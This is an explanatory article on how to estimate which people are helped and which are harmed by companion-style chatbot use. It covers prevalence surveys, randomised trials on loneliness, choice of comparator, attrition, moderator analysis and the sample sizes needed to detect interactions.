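# Estimating who is helped and who is harmed by companion-style AI use

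## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Companion-style use of AI means using a chatbot for company, friendship, romance or emotional support. Some people do this with products built for the purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, and others with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Linthicum (2026) calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category" in *AI Companions*, a report on a Stanford workshop.

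Researchers want to know whether companion-style AI use leaves people better or worse off. Most have measured an average effect, and their averages conflict, partly because different trials compare the chatbot with different things. An average effect of zero also doesn't show that a chatbot is harmless, because the chatbot could make one user less lonely and another lonelier by the same amount. The harder question is which users benefit, which are harmed, and how an investigator could tell them apart.

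### How common companion-style use is

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship depend heavily on the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that in February 2026, 4% of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Three months later, Rainie and Husser's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of American internet-using adults as companion users. It counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment, which 66% of the group selected. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of all internet-using adults, which is roughly in line with Pew's figure for companionship.

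*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 adults in Britain about using AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, treated as one category. A third had used AI for one of these purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

Younger people report more companion use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion. Published figures for American teenagers vary widely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media use, that 72% had tried an AI companion at least once and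 13% used one daily. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 12% use AI for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. The 72% figure includes teenagers who tried a companion only once, a much lower threshold than going to a chatbot for support.

Company logs give still smaller numbers. *People use AI for companionship much less than we're led to think* (Iyer, 2025) reports that Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional support or personal advice in 2025, and under 0.5% as companionship and roleplay combined. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* lists 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% as games and role-play. These figures are compatible with the surveys because they count messages or conversations, while the surveys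 count people. Someone who asks for code a hundred times a month and for comfort twice counts as a companion-style user in a survey, but only about 2% of their logged requests are for comfort.

Most companion-style use happens on general-purpose assistants. Among the British adults who reported any such use, 68% had used a general-purpose system and 5% a product designed for companionship. Respondents could tick several products, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the same survey. Among the American companion users whom Rainie and Husser surveyed, 54% named ChatGPT as their main chatbot, 27% Gemini and 1% Character.AI, though that question covered use for any purpose. Another survey suggests that dedicated companions are more widely used. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 20.2% of 2,002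 British adults had at some time used an AI companion such as Replika or Character.AI. But 92.7% of their respondents, all from an online panel, had used a language model, against 58% of the public in an Ipsos survey that they cite, so the panel probably leans towards keen users. Nearly a third of those who had tried a companion had done so only once or twice.

The two kinds of product also overlap in use. *Digital Companionship* (2025) describes ChatGPT and Replika users who move between companionship and practical help. A researcher who recruits only on Replika therefore sees a small and perhaps unusual part of companion-style use.

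### What the studies measure

Four outcomes come up repeatedly. Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. Social contact is the amount of time a person spends with others, and a lack of it is social isolation. A chatbot could reduce both loneliness and social contact, because someone who feels less lonely may be less inclined to ring a friend. Mood is how good or bad a person feels, over minutes or weeks. Dependence covers reliance on the chatbot and distress at losing it. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, asked participants each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended.

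The evidence is stronger for some of these outcomes and types of system than for others. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) mapped 58 sources and found the strongest support for short-term symptom relief from therapeutic chatbots, which deliver a structured mental-health programme. It judged the evidence for lasting reductions in loneliness from open-ended companions to be still emerging. A result from a therapeutic chatbot is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a romantic partner on Character.AI.

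Many large surveys measure loneliness with the three-item UCLA scale, which Mary Elizabeth Hughes and colleagues published in 2004 as a short form of a 20-item questionnaire. It asks how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. "Hardly ever" scores 1, "some of the time" 2 and "often" 3, so the total ranges from 3 to 9, with higher totals indicating more loneliness. Someone who gives each answer once scores 6, and many researchers classify people who score 6 or more as lonely.

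A scale this short can miss benefits. A person who starts at 3, the lowest score, cannot score any better whatever the chatbot does, so a study can seem to show that only lonely people benefit when the scale could not record improvement in the rest. The cut-off at 6 also hides the size of changes, because a move from 5 to 6 makes a person newly "lonely" while a move from 6 to 9 leaves the label unchanged. To compare results across scales, researchers convert them into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores have an SD of 2 points, a fall of 1 point is an effect of 0.5 SD.

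### One person's effect and the average effect

Each of six hypothetical users has two possible loneliness scores, one after a month with a chatbot and one after the same month without it. Statisticians call these the person's potential outcomes. In reality, no one could observe both scores for the same person, but this example assumes we can.

| User | Lives alone | Score without | Score with | Individual effect |
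|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Ben | yes | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Carla | yes | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Dev | no | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Ella | no | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Finn | no | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Mean | | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

The individual effect is a person's score with the chatbot minus their score without it. On this scale, a negative number means the chatbot helped. The average effect is the mean of the six individual effects. It is zero, although Ana, Ben and Dev are better off with the chatbot and Carla, Ella and Finn are worse off. The share harmed is the fraction of people whose outcome is worse with the chatbot than it would have been without it, which here is one half.

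The conditional average effect (CATE) is the average effect among people who share a measured trait. It is −1 for the three people who live alone and +1 for the three who live with others. These two averages are more informative than the overall average of zero, but they still don't describe every person in each group. Carla lives alone, for example, and using the chatbot made her lonelier.

In symbols, write Y(1) for a person's score with the chatbot, Y(0) for the score without it and X for the measured traits. Then:

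- individual effect = Y(1) − Y(0)
- average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the mean over the population
- conditional average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], the same mean among people whose traits are x
- share harmed = P(Y(1) > Y(0)), where P stands for the proportion of people and a higher score is worse

"Without" also needs a definition. It could mean writing a journal, texting a person or carrying on as usual, and the numbers in the third column would be different for each.

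In reality nobody lives the same month twice. A researcher who tosses coins and ends up assigning Ana, Dev and Ella to the chatbot sees only this:

| User | Lives alone | Score without | Score with | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | ? | 6 | ? |
| Ben | yes | 7 | ? | ? |
| Carla | yes | 6 | ? | ? |
| Dev | no | ? | 4 | ? |
| Ella | no | ? | 6 | ? |
| Finn | no | 3 | ? | ? |
| Mean of visible scores | | 5.33 | 5.33 | |

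The researcher can still estimate the mean of the last column without seeing its entries. The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, so the researcher needs only the means of the "with" and "without" columns, not both scores for any one person. Random assignment lets the researcher estimate those means. A coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, regardless of how lonely people are or how they would respond, so those who get it are a fair sample of the whole "with" column and the rest are a fair sample of the "without" column.

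The two visible means happen to be equal here, but another toss could have given a misleading estimate. There are 20 ways to choose three users out of six, and the resulting estimates range from −2 to +2. Their mean is zero, the true average effect, and in a trial of thousands the estimates would cluster tightly around it. With enough people in each group, randomisation also recovers conditional averages, such as the average effect among people who live alone, because the researcher can record that trait before the toss.

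The share harmed can't be calculated with the same shortcut, because it depends on which two scores belong to the same person. Suppose the chatbot had no effect, so that Ana would score 6 with or without it, Ben 7, Carla 6, Dev 4, Ella 6 and Finn 3. The trial would produce the same six observed scores as in the first table, even though half the users end up lonelier there and none do in this case. No analysis of those six scores can distinguish the two cases, though trial data can still set limits on the share harmed.

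Without the coin toss, even the estimate of the average effect can be wrong. If the three people who live alone choose to use the chatbot and the other three don't, the users score 6 on average and the non-users 4. A survey would then find users two points lonelier, even though the chatbot lowered their scores by a point on average, from 7 to 6. Gallup also found that young companion users were lonelier than their peers, and Gault quotes its researchers as saying they couldn't determine whether the loneliness came before or after the use.

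Asking users directly does not fill in the missing column either. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center's full report on Rainie and Husser's survey, reports that 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes felt better after interacting with AI, and 16% said they often or sometimes felt worse. Neither figure measures the share helped or harmed, because a person who feels better after an hour of chatting might have felt better after spending that hour another way. Transcripts have the same gap. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzed roughly 38,000 conversations, and the company's researchers acknowledge that they cannot measure whom people would have asked instead.

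### Moderators and predictors of outcome

In the six-user table, living alone is a moderator, which means that the size or direction of the effect varies with this trait. A moderator has to be measured before the use begins, because a month with a chatbot could itself change it. A predictor of outcome is a trait that goes with better or worse scores whether or not the person uses the chatbot. People often confuse the two, and more so with loneliness than with most traits. In an invented case, the chatbot lowers everyone's score by exactly one point.

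| | Score without | Score with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely at the start | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Not lonely at the start | 5 | 4 | −1 |

Lonely people do worse in both columns, so loneliness predicts the outcome, but it does not moderate the effect, because the last column is the same in both rows. A researcher who studied only the users would see the lonely ones finish at 6 and the others at 4, and might well report that the chatbot is bad for lonely people. If a developer then cut lonely users off, it would leave each of them one point worse off. Loneliness would be a moderator if the last column differed between the rows, for example if the lonely users went from 7 to 8 while the others still went from 5 to 4.

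A single trait can predict both a user's outcome without the chatbot and the chatbot's effect on that user. Without the chatbot, the three invented users who live alone average 7 and the other three average 4, and the effect also differs between the two groups. A trait may also be associated with whether someone starts using the chatbot. Among the American companion users, 29% of the least sociable had turned to AI when lonely, against 15% of the most sociable, according to Rainie and Husser. A developer can learn from these figures who is more likely to turn to AI when lonely, but not how the chatbot affects them.

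### The order of the work

An investigator first defines what companion-style AI use is being compared with, because the estimated effect depends on what people would do without it. The investigator then tests whether the effect varies with traits chosen in advance, such as loneliness or living alone. Recording these predictions before the data arrive leaves less room for picking out a lucky result. It is worth searching for traits nobody thought of only after these tests, using methods such as causal forests, which average many decision trees to estimate how the effect varies with measured traits. That search needs far more data and produces more false leads.

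Even a very narrow subgroup can include someone like Carla, so the investigator may go on to study individual people, each of whom has periods of using the chatbot and periods of not using it, in random order. Deciding what to change comes last and needs separate evidence, because a developer can know that a chatbot makes some users lonelier without knowing which different behaviour would make them less lonely.

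## Choosing the comparison and the people to study

Whether a chatbot helped someone depends on what that person would have done without it. Researchers have compared companion-style use with sitting alone, watching videos, playing word games, writing in a journal and texting another student. Their trials have lasted from 15 minutes to four weeks, with participants ranging from first-year students to established ChatGPT users. Two trials that differ in these ways can have opposite results and both be correct.

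### One chatbot against three alternatives

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared a chatbot with several alternatives in one experiment. The researchers assigned people recruited online to spend 15 minutes chatting with a companion built on GPT-3 (an early OpenAI language model), texting another participant, using YouTube, or doing nothing without a device. Participants rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

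| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot's effect is the change in loneliness among people who used it minus the change in the comparison group. The chatbot lowered loneliness by 11.7 points compared with doing nothing, 3.7 points compared with YouTube, and about zero compared with interacting with another person. Much of the 11.7-point difference arose because the people who did nothing grew lonelier. Few chatbot users would otherwise spend the time as that group did, sitting without a phone.

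The paper's conclusion that the chatbot beat YouTube is also weaker than it looks. It rests largely on the fact that scores fell significantly in the chatbot group, while the fall in the YouTube group just missed significance (p = 0.064). The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the 3.7-point gap that runs from about 8 points in the chatbot's favour to 1 point in YouTube's. The researchers also dropped 305 of 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, mostly because of one confusing question, though they report that the results held when they included everyone. They moved people who found no human partner within a minute into a different group, which weakens the randomisation.

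In a later experiment with 1,381 people, the same team compared three chatbots built on the same model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after 15 minutes with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant. It did not fall with a bot that could only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Comparing chatbots helps a developer decide how warm to make a model because it estimates the value of a warm manner, but it doesn't estimate the value of having a chatbot at all.

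The right comparator therefore depends on the decision. A university choosing between buying a chatbot and pairing up its students needs to compare the chatbot with a human partner. A developer wondering whether its product leaves users worse off needs to know what they would do without it, which for most people is probably a mixture of scrolling, watching television, spending time with other people and doing nothing in particular. Kirk and colleagues got different answers from two comparators. After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics with an AI had slightly worse emotional health than people who had debated policy with it, but were no different from people who had had a single session. The researchers did not randomise the second comparison.

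### Relief after a chat and loneliness after weeks

A rating taken straight after a chat can't show whether the relief lasts. De Freitas and colleagues followed up with a week-long trial. One group chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day, while a control group only rated its loneliness once a day. Among the 314 people who finished the week of chats, loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points (0.20 SD) from before a chat to after it. Their ratings after chatting were also about 5 points lower than those of the 362 controls who finished.

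Most of that relief must have worn off by the next day. If each day's fall had lasted, loneliness would have dropped by about 41 points in a week, more than the group's average score before chatting. Instead, it fell by roughly a point a day, and it fell in the control group too. The researchers suggest the daily check-ins themselves may have felt supportive. The control group also spent only 1.4 minutes a day on the study, compared with 19.8 for the chatbot group, so any pleasant 15-minute activity might have reduced loneliness as much.

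Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues chose tougher comparators and measured loneliness over a longer period. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, a release from the University of British Columbia, describes their trial of 296 first-term students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with "Sam", a bot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The students completed the UCLA loneliness scale before the trial and on day 15. The team registered the study in advance, according to the preprint, *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*.

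Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a person and by around 2% among those who used the chatbot or kept a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Yet students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam, the chatbot, than after journaling. This fits the week-long trial, since a chat can make someone feel better that evening but leave them about as lonely two weeks later.

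First-year students live among hundreds of potential friends, and Dunn points out that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as the elderly. Trials have not yet shown whether this is true. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials that measured loneliness, with 190 participants in total. The combined estimate was a 0.67 SD fall in loneliness, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.57 SD to a rise of 1.23 SD, so the result is compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm.

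In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days on either Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or *New York Times* word games. Word games are a good control because they also involve typing alone on an app with daily rewards. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a questionnaire score covering friendships, family and belonging. The Replika group did report a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14 (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale), but not on day 21. That could mean the chatbot increased people's desire for contact, or that it left a need unmet.

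This null result does not rule out a real effect. With 78 finishers in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.45 SD or larger. It would usually miss an effect a quarter of that size, which could still matter across millions of users.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) report in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* that four weeks of daily personal conversations with AI raised loneliness in a French trial, compared with carrying on as usual. The trial followed more than 12,000 adults, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

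These trials showed relief after minutes, no effect after two or three weeks and harm after four, but the differences can't be attributed to duration alone because the comparators and participants also varied. None of the trials randomly assigned people to shorter and longer periods of use against the same alternative. Surveys can follow existing users for longer, but without random assignment.

### Giving people AI and taking it away

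In all the trials so far, researchers gave a chatbot to people who mostly had not gone looking for one. An investigator can instead recruit people who already use AI and randomly assign some of them to stop. Both designs estimate an average effect, but for different groups of people.

A trial that assigns people to use a chatbot estimates the average effect among those willing to be assigned one, many of whom would never have chosen it themselves. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, 14 of the 65 Replika participants who answered a follow-up survey had used it again, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. A null result in such a group is weak evidence about the minority who would have kept using the chatbot, who are the people who become companion users. The design is suited to estimating what would happen if a school or health service started offering a chatbot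 to everyone.

A study that takes AI away from people who already use it estimates the average effect on those users, which is closer to what a developer wants to know about its customers. But stopping for two weeks differs from never having started, because friendships that lapsed during a year of use may take longer than two weeks to revive. Stopping may also cause its own discomfort, or a burst of socialising that wouldn't last.

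Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran the largest test of this kind described here. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. The one-day group was the control, so that both groups had signed up to quit and participants could not easily guess which group was the control.

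Two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by 0.10 SD relative to the control group (p = 0.028). The abstainers also saw more people in person (0.18 SD) and felt more socially supported (0.10 SD), but their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered a follow-up. The abstainers could use AI again by then but reported using it less than the controls did, which may partly explain the later gap.

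The researchers then tested whether the effect varied with two aspects of earlier use. Stopping reduced loneliness more for people who had held a ChatGPT account longer (β = −0.109, p = 0.021), but the effect did not vary significantly with daily time spent on AI (β = 0.002, p = 0.965). If the researchers measured account age in SD units, as is usual, stopping lowered loneliness by about 0.21 SD for someone whose account age was one SD above average and had about no effect for someone one SD below.

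Both traits are valid candidate moderators because participants reported them before the trial began. But the trial did not assign tenure at random. People who opened accounts early may differ in age, job or temperament, and one of those differences could matter rather than tenure itself. The result for daily time is also less reassuring than it looks, because the trial excluded people who used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day and relied on participants' own estimates of their time.

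The bigger limit is that 84.4% of these people used AI most often for productivity. A fifth had never used it socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The effect seems to have come partly from abstainers taking practical requests to other people. In 7.7% of their written answers, they described asking a friend, relative or colleague for something they would otherwise have asked an AI for, such as a recipe. The trial is therefore good evidence that practical AI use displaces some human contact, but it is weak evidence about companionship. Someone who talks to a chatbot at night because there is nobody else to talk to might find stopping much harder and benefit less from it.

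### Why time spent chatting can't be the moderator

Many worries about AI companions concern heavy users. The most detailed trial data on these users come from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Working with OpenAI, the researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and 981 people completed the study. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

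No group went without a chatbot. Loneliness fell very slightly over the month, but as the researchers acknowledge, a holiday or a change of season could have caused the drop. The trial can compare voice with text, or personal topics with open-ended ones, but it can't show whether using ChatGPT made anyone more or less lonely.

Participants who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and socialised less. The association with loneliness was small. Each extra SD of daily time went with a loneliness score about 0.03 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, or 0.04 SD. The researchers randomly assigned the mode and the topic, but participants chose how long to chat, from an average of one minute a day to nearly 28, so the association is observational.

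Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may chat more and finish the month lonelier because of the break-up, even if the chatbot caused none of the loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, doesn't remove this problem, because the break-up came later.

For the same reason, time spent during the study can't be a moderator. A moderator has to be fixed before assignment, and here assignment changed how much time people spent. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Heavy users in the text group are therefore different sorts of people from heavy users in the voice groups.

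A hypothetical example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Each group has 100 people, of whom 20 will finish the month with a loneliness score of 3 and 80 with a score of 2, whichever chatbot they get. In the text group, only the 20 lonelier people chat heavily. In the engaging-voice group, 30 of the others also chat heavily because the voice is more fun.

| | Text | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
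| Heavy users | 20 people, mean 3.0 | 50 people, mean 2.4 |
| Light users | 80 people, mean 2.0 | 50 people, mean 2.0 |
| Everyone | 100 people, mean 2.2 | 100 people, mean 2.2 |

The voice did not change anyone's loneliness. But an analyst who compared heavy users with the voice to heavy users without it would conclude that it reduced loneliness by 0.6 points, because the voice led more cheerful people to become heavy users, which lowered that group's average loneliness.

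This affects some of the best-known findings from the trial. Fang and colleagues report that both voices left people less lonely than text did, but the advantage disappeared with heavy use. Their main comparison of voice with text adjusts for daily minutes, and the follow-up compares the modes at different levels of use, so both depend on a variable that the voices had changed. Comparing the modes without accounting for minutes would avoid this problem. To learn about heavy users, an investigator can record people's habits before assignment, as Zhao and colleagues did, or randomly assign the number of minutes.

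Participants also spent far less time with the chatbot than committed companion users do. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required five, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. Their results are therefore weak evidence about someone who spends every evening with a Character.AI partner.

### People who leave, break the rules or never take part

Randomisation makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long trial, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, against 14% of the control group. People who disliked the chats had more reason to quit, which would make the chatbot look more helpful than it was. The researchers matched the remaining participants on demographics such as age and sex, which can't correct for how much someone disliked the chats. They also repeated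 the analysis with the dropouts included and got similar results.

In the abstention trial, by contrast, dropout was higher in the control group, at 25.7% by the final survey compared with 14.1% among the abstainers. Abstainers could earn an $80 bonus for complying, while controls could earn $5.71. By a rough calculation, the whole 0.10 SD effect would vanish if the missing controls were on average 0.4 SD less lonely than the analysis assumed. That would be a large difference, and Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they weighted the data to account for dropout, but an effect this small leaves little room for error.

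Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981. They excluded, among others, anyone who skipped three daily tasks in a row or sent too few messages. A participant who stopped because the chatbot made them miserable would be missing from the results. Guingrich and Graziano lost only 15% of participants, in similar numbers from each group, though they too analysed only those who finished.

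Among people who completed the abstention trial, 81% of the two-week group abstained fully, against 92% of the one-day group. Comparing the groups as assigned, regardless of whether people abstained, preserves the randomisation and estimates the effect of being asked to stop. The effect of actually stopping is probably somewhat larger. If people who broke the rules got no benefit, dividing the estimated effect of 0.10 SD by 0.81 gives about 0.12 SD. That overcorrects, because even a single message counted as a violation. Dropping the rule-breakers instead would undermine the randomisation, since people who can manage two weeks without AI probably differ from those who can't.

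The most worrying missing participants are those who never enrol. Researchers often exclude anyone who is suicidal or severely ill, because it would be hard to justify assigning them to an untested companion or taking away one they rely on. Excluding them can hide the harm that prompted the research. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are at high risk, and a chatbot raises their loneliness by 2 SD but lowers everyone else's by 0.05 SD. The average effect over all 1,000 is close to zero. A trial that excluded those 20 people would show a small benefit and include none of the people badly harmed.

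A trial can also lose them without an explicit exclusion rule. Fang and colleagues list only two entry criteria, being over 18 and fluent in English, but their participants had to keep up daily tasks and surveys for a month, which is hard for someone in crisis. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably screened out the most attached users. Neither trial included teenagers, who use companions more than adults do.

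Even studies that include vulnerable people seldom include enough of them. Guingrich and Graziano sorted their Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and mental-health conditions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they thought the chatbot had affected their social lives. Because the groups were small and the outcome was the users' own opinion of the impact, this is weak evidence that vulnerable users fare no worse. Kirk and colleagues also caution that their sample of the general population doesn't settle what happens to vulnerable users.

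The table sets out what each trial compared and whose average effect it estimates.

| Trial | Design and length | Comparator | Target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, short sessions | Assigned use, 15 minutes | A person, YouTube, nothing or a less caring bot | Online survey-takers, few of them seeking a companion |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | Assigned use, 15 minutes a day | Rating one's loneliness once a day | Online survey-takers willing to chat daily |
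| UBC student trial | Assigned use, two weeks | Texting a fellow student, or a one-sentence journal | First-term university students |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Assigned use of Replika, three weeks | Word games | Adults willing to try a companion, most of whom later stopped |
| Fang and colleagues | Assigned mode and topic, four weeks | Other versions of the same chatbot | Adults willing to use ChatGPT daily; no estimate of use against non-use |
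| Zhao and colleagues | Abstention, two weeks | One day's abstention, then AI as usual | Established, mainly practical ChatGPT users willing to stop for pay |

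## Testing whether a named trait changes the effect

To test whether a chatbot helps people who live alone and harms people who don't, researchers can add one interaction term to the regression analysis of a randomised trial. Finding enough participants is hard, because the difference between two groups' effects is usually smaller than the average effect and its estimate is always noisier. Even trials with thousands of people can miss such a difference.

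### The interaction model

The investigator records the trait before assigning anyone to the chatbot, runs the trial, and fits this equation to the final scores:

Y = a + bT + cX + dTX + gB + e

Y is a person's loneliness at the end and B is their loneliness at the start. T is 1 for people assigned to the chatbot and 0 for the control group. X is 1 for people who live alone and 0 for people who live with others, so the product TX is 1 only for people who live alone and were assigned to the chatbot. e is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

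Suppose an invented trial gives a = 2.0, b = +0.4, c = +0.6, d = −0.9 and g = 0.5, on a scale where higher scores mean more loneliness.

- b is the chatbot's effect on people who live with others. It makes them 0.4 points lonelier.
- c is the gap between people who live alone and people who don't, among those without the chatbot who started out equally lonely. Living alone predicts a score 0.6 points higher.
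- d is the difference between the chatbot's effects in the two groups, which statisticians call the interaction. If d is not zero, living alone is a moderator.
- g is the carry-over from the starting score. Someone who starts one point lonelier finishes half a point lonelier.
- a sets the overall level and has no interest of its own.

For people who start at 6, the equation gives these final scores:

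| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with others | 5.0 | 5.4 | +0.4 |
| Lives alone | 5.6 | 5.1 | −0.5 |

The interaction is the second effect minus the first, or −0.9. If half the participants live alone, the average effect is only −0.05.

The coefficient b is the effect for someone whose X is zero, though people often misread it as the average effect. The difference matters most when X is measured on a scale. Scores on the three-item UCLA loneliness questionnaire, for example, start at 3, so b would be the effect at a score nobody can have. Researchers avoid this by subtracting the average from everyone's score, so that zero means average loneliness. The equation also assumes that the effect changes in a straight line as the trait increases. If a chatbot helped moderately lonely people and did nothing for the least and most lonely, d could be near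 zero even though the effect depended heavily on loneliness.

A moderator may only be correlated with the trait that changes the effect. Living alone, like account age in Zhao and colleagues' trial, wasn't randomly assigned, so a related trait such as the user's age could be responsible. A developer could still use living alone to identify which users are at risk, but helping them find flatmates wouldn't fix the problem if their age were the real moderator.

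### Why two separate p-values don't show a difference

A test of whether a trait changes the effect should compare the groups' effects directly. A common shortcut is to analyse each group separately and see which results are significant, but this can mislead. Suppose a chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.20 SD among people who live alone and by 0.10 SD among the rest, each with a standard error of 0.08. The first effect is significant (p = 0.01) and the second is not (p = 0.21), but that doesn't show that the chatbot works only for people who live alone. The difference between the effects is 0.10 SD, with a standard error of √(0.08² + 0.08²), or 0.11, which gives p = 0.38. Two groups with identical true effects would often differ by this much.

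De Freitas and colleagues made a version of this mistake when they compared their chatbot with YouTube. Kirk and colleagues reasoned the same way about two trials, one with a month of AI conversations and the other with a single session. After the month, warmer models had raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points out of 100 relative to colder ones (p < 0.001). In the single-session trial the gap was 1.3 points (p = 0.51). The published figures imply a p-value of roughly 0.03 to 0.06 for the difference between these gaps, so the evidence that they differ is only suggestive. The researchers also didn't randomise people between the two trials.

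The shortcut can also miss a difference between groups. A chatbot could have a statistically significant benefit in both groups and still help one three times as much as the other.

### How the scale can create an interaction

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the units. In this invented example, the outcome is the share of people who count as lonely after a month.

| | Lonely without | Lonely with | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
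|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | 60% | 50% | −10 points | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Lives with others | 20% | 14.3% | −5.7 points | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Three correct calculations give different answers about whom the chatbot helps more. In percentage points, it reduces loneliness more among people who live alone. As a ratio, it reduces loneliness more among people who live with others, since the share who are lonely falls by 29%, compared with 17% among people who live alone. In odds (the number of lonely people divided by the number who aren't), the effect is the same in both groups, so there is no interaction.

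The difference in percentage points is the most useful measure for deciding whom a product helps, because it translates directly into numbers of people. Out of every 100 users, ten fewer are lonely in the first group and about six fewer in the second. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, measures effects in odds. A researcher who finds no interaction this way hasn't shown that the chatbot helps the same share of users in each group.

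People who start near the lowest score on the UCLA loneliness scale have little room to improve, which can create an interaction. An interaction in which the chatbot helps one group and harms the other is less likely to be an artifact of measurement, because switching from percentage points to ratios or odds can't turn a rise in the share of lonely people into a fall.

### Sixteen times as many people

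In a trial of N people, half have the chatbot and half don't, and their scores have a standard deviation of σ. Each group's mean comes from N/2 people, so its variance is 2σ²/N. The estimated average effect is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of theirs, 4σ²/N. Its standard error is the square root of that, 2σ/√N.

Estimating the interaction requires four means, one each for people who live alone with the chatbot, alone without it, with others and the chatbot, and with others without it. If the trait also splits the sample evenly, each mean comes from N/4 people and has a variance of 4σ²/N. The four variances add up to 16σ²/N, so the standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the average effect.

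A study has an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05 when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With 8,000 people, that means an average effect of 0.06 SD or an interaction of 0.125 SD. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) gives the same figure for the average effect in the analysis plan for its French trial, but gives no equivalent for interactions.

Interactions are usually smaller than average effects and harder to estimate precisely. Suppose a chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.125 SD in one half of the sample and 0.075 SD in the other. The average effect is 0.10 SD, which a trial can detect with about 3,100 people. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 0.05 SD. It is half the size of the average effect and has twice the standard error, so the ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter as large. Since that ratio grows with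 the square root of the sample size, detecting the interaction takes 4² = 16 times as many people, or about 50,000.

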